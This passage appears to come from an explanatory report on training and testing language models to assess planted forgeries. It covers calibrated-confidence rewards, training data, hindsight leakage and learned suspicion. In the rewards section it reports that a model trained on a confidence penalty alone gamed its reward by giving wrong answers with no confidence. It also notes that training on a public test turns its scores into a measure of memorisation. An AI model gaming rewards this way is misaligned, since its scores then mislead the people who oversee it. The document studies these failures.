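If the model's estimate falls from 40 to 25 per cent just after the exposure, the excess is 15 points, because the correct drop in the answer key is zero. If the estimate is 25 per cent after the model learns that a supporter forged the memo, the excess is 10 points, because 5 points of the drop were justified. A negative excess is also a mistake, because it means the model still rates the claim too likely. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examines the related question of how models revise a belief when its support is withdrawn, but measuring spillover this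 way is only a proposal.

Consistency across sides is the average difference between a model's answers to a story and to its swapped copy. A model that always outputs "unknown" would have perfect consistency, so this score is informative only alongside the other scores.

### Rewards for calibrated probabilities

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers more than others. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded conclusion, and the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states its confidence as q, the reward is

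R = a − (q − a)²

Suppose the model's answer has probability p of being right. The average reward is highest when the model states a confidence of q = p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model in this way on questions from which they had sometimes removed the necessary evidence. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, while its accuracy was almost the same, at 62 rather than 63 per cent. On other kinds of question, the new reward reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21, a large improvement, but a model could still badly misjudge its own reliability on an unfamiliar subject such as forged memos.

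The reward for being right is essential. With the confidence penalty alone, the average reward is −p(1 − p), which is highest when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) includes a model trained on that penalty alone. It got none of the medium-difficulty questions right but had a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001, evidently because it had learned to give wrong answers and express no confidence in them. A trainer can avoid this by fixing the statement the model has to judge, such as "the company made this memo", so that the model cannot choose an easy falsehood.

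Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one would bring the problem back, even if the reward for being right were kept. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and a model could score higher with an answer it rates as certain to be wrong than with one that has an even chance of being right.

The training algorithm can also distort the probabilities a model learns to report. One common algorithm divides each reward by the spread of the rewards for several answers to the same question. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that this division changes the reported probabilities but leaves accuracy largely the same, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not notice the change.

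### Where the training cases could come from

Forecasting questions are a convenient source of training data because their answers eventually become known, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training a small open model on about 2,100 such questions reduced its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. A fact-checker could train on similar questions about disputed evidence, such as whether a newspaper will retract a story by a certain date or whether an inspection will find skipped brake checks.

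Questions about a forgery's origin are harder to use for training and testing, because most forgers are never identified. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed if it were true. "Who forged the memo?" doesn't meet that standard, and a model trained only on solved cases would learn how often each kind of forger gets caught or confesses rather than how often each kind forges.

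One solution is to reward good reasoning without waiting for the answer. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade a forecasting model's searches, treatment of evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes without knowing the outcome. Invented facts earned −1, regardless of the quality of the rest. On 126 questions from a prediction market, this stage of training improved the forecasting model's Brier score from 0.162 to 0.147. The market's human forecasters did better, scoring 0.134.

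Chai and colleagues justify their method with 150 attempts at 30 questions, in which forecasts with reasoning errors were right about as often as forecasts without them. They conclude that outcomes don't reveal bad reasoning. The result could also mean that some errors on their list do little harm. The better scores after training support the method more strongly, although 126 questions is a small sample.

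A similar marking scheme for disputed evidence could penalise a model for treating repeated reports as independent, for dropping a claim because of one forgery, or for alleging that evidence was planted because somebody benefited. A marker can recognise these mistakes even in cases that nobody ever solves. But if the marker is too suspicious, the model will learn to be too suspicious as well.

Invented cases solve the shortage of known answers, because their writers decide who forged what. But a model trained on them also learns the writers' assumptions. If every story gives plants a 9 per cent share, the model may learn to say "9 per cent" about everything. The writers should vary the rates from story to story and include them in the case file, so that the model has to use the figures it is given.

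Invented cases should also come in pairs that differ only in the feature the model ought to ignore. Su and colleagues tried this by training models on each claim twice, swapping the trust labels but keeping the correct verdict the same. In a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the share of verdicts that changed with the labels fell by between 7 and 35 per cent in four of six tests. They detected no effect in a model twice as large, so it is uncertain whether the method would help the much larger models that people use.

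There are too few documented cases of planted fabrications to train a model on them alone. Léo Taxil and James Randi both announced what they had done, so their cases could also teach a model to expect a confession. Historical cases are more useful as worked examples. A trainer could stop Taxil's story in 1896, ask the model what a careful Catholic reader should have believed, and compare its reasoning with what the bishop of Charleston had already reported.

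Developers can also leave some of the work to tools outside the model, such as the harness that Robinson and colleagues built. Chai and colleagues' forecaster keeps a written record of its probabilities, evidence, past searches and remaining questions, and clears everything else from its working memory. This improved an untrained model's Brier score from 0.221 to 0.193. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a separate model, with only a billion parameters, that corrects a larger model's stated probabilities.

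The most useful tool for assessing a suspected plant might be a simple calculator. The model would estimate how often each possible origin would produce such a fake, and the calculator would work out the probabilities and show them in a table, where users could change any figure they disagreed with. The calculator would prevent mistakes in the arithmetic but not in the estimates, and the neat table could lead users to mistake guesses for measurements.

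### Famous cases and hindsight

A model that has read about Taxil's confession cannot be fairly tested on what people should have believed in 1896. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned afterwards.

A model with no training data about the later events would be better. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained only on text from before that date. It could not have memorised the outcome of the Niger uranium papers or the Killian memos. But its training data would also contain nothing about the CIA or Microsoft Word, so the tester would have to explain so much that the explanation might give away the answer. It is also much weaker than current models, so its performance would be a poor guide to theirs.

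Other methods try to detect hindsight instead of preventing it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) estimates how much a model's score benefits from memory by comparing its scores on questions resolved before and after its training data ended, adjusting for difficulty. This needs many questions, and only a handful of plants are documented. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's explanation into separate claims and dates each one, which would work even on a single case. If a model asked to judge Taxil as of 1896 gave something he said in 1897 as a reason for doubt, the tester could discard the answer.

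New cases are the best protection. A tester could record a model's probabilities while a forgery is still in dispute and score them if its origin ever becomes known, though this would be slow.

### Learned suspicion

Training a model to recognise planted fakes could easily make it flag too many. The training set has to contain plenty of plants for the model to learn from, so they will be much more common there than in the world. If half the fakes in training are plants and the real share is 9 per cent, trainers need to multiply the model's odds that a fake is a plant by 9/91. An estimate of 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, then falls to about 0.9 to 1, or 47 per cent. This correction requires knowing the real share, which nobody has measured, but trainers can at least test the model on sets with different shares of plants and publish how its classifications change.

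Training can change whom a model trusts even when it doesn't reward suspicion. When Su and colleagues trained the larger of their two models to give correct verdicts, the share of its verdicts that changed with the trust labels rose from 10.5 to 15 per cent, although the reward did not depend on the labels. Every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be false, which may be how the model learned the shortcut. Similarly, if every planted fabrication in a training set has a crude flaw, a model could learn to treat crude flaws as the sign of a plant. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) reports a related shift in whom fact-checking models believe after they are trained with a publicly available recipe.

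Instructions are not a reliable fix. When Su and colleagues wrote their rule about trust labels into the prompt, one model's share of changed verdicts rose from 8.9 to 20 per cent. Nearly all of the changes were to or from "not enough information", partly because the same prompt advised caution when only low-trust sources were available. An instruction to "consider whether an opponent planted this" might similarly make a model more hesitant about everything without making it better at recognising planted fabrications.

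### Whether to publish the test

A public test set would let outsiders check a developer's claims, but it would also show planters which clues an assistant looks for. If the answer key treats an early request for the disproof as strong evidence of a plant, a careful planter will have a friend make the request. He et al. found that attacks on fact-checking systems worked better when the attackers could read the systems' published reasons. Developers may also train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and its scores would then measure memorization.

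The basic trick is already public, since Alistair McAlpine recommended it in a 1998 book. Information about which fakes current assistants mishandle is more sensitive. Testers could publish the test's design, its scoring rules and a few sample stories, while keeping the other stories private and replacing them regularly. Outside researchers would need access to the private stories to check that the answer keys are fair, especially where the keys rely on invented rates. Some planters might learn from the samples, but they would learn more by asking a public chatbot about their own forgery before releasing it.
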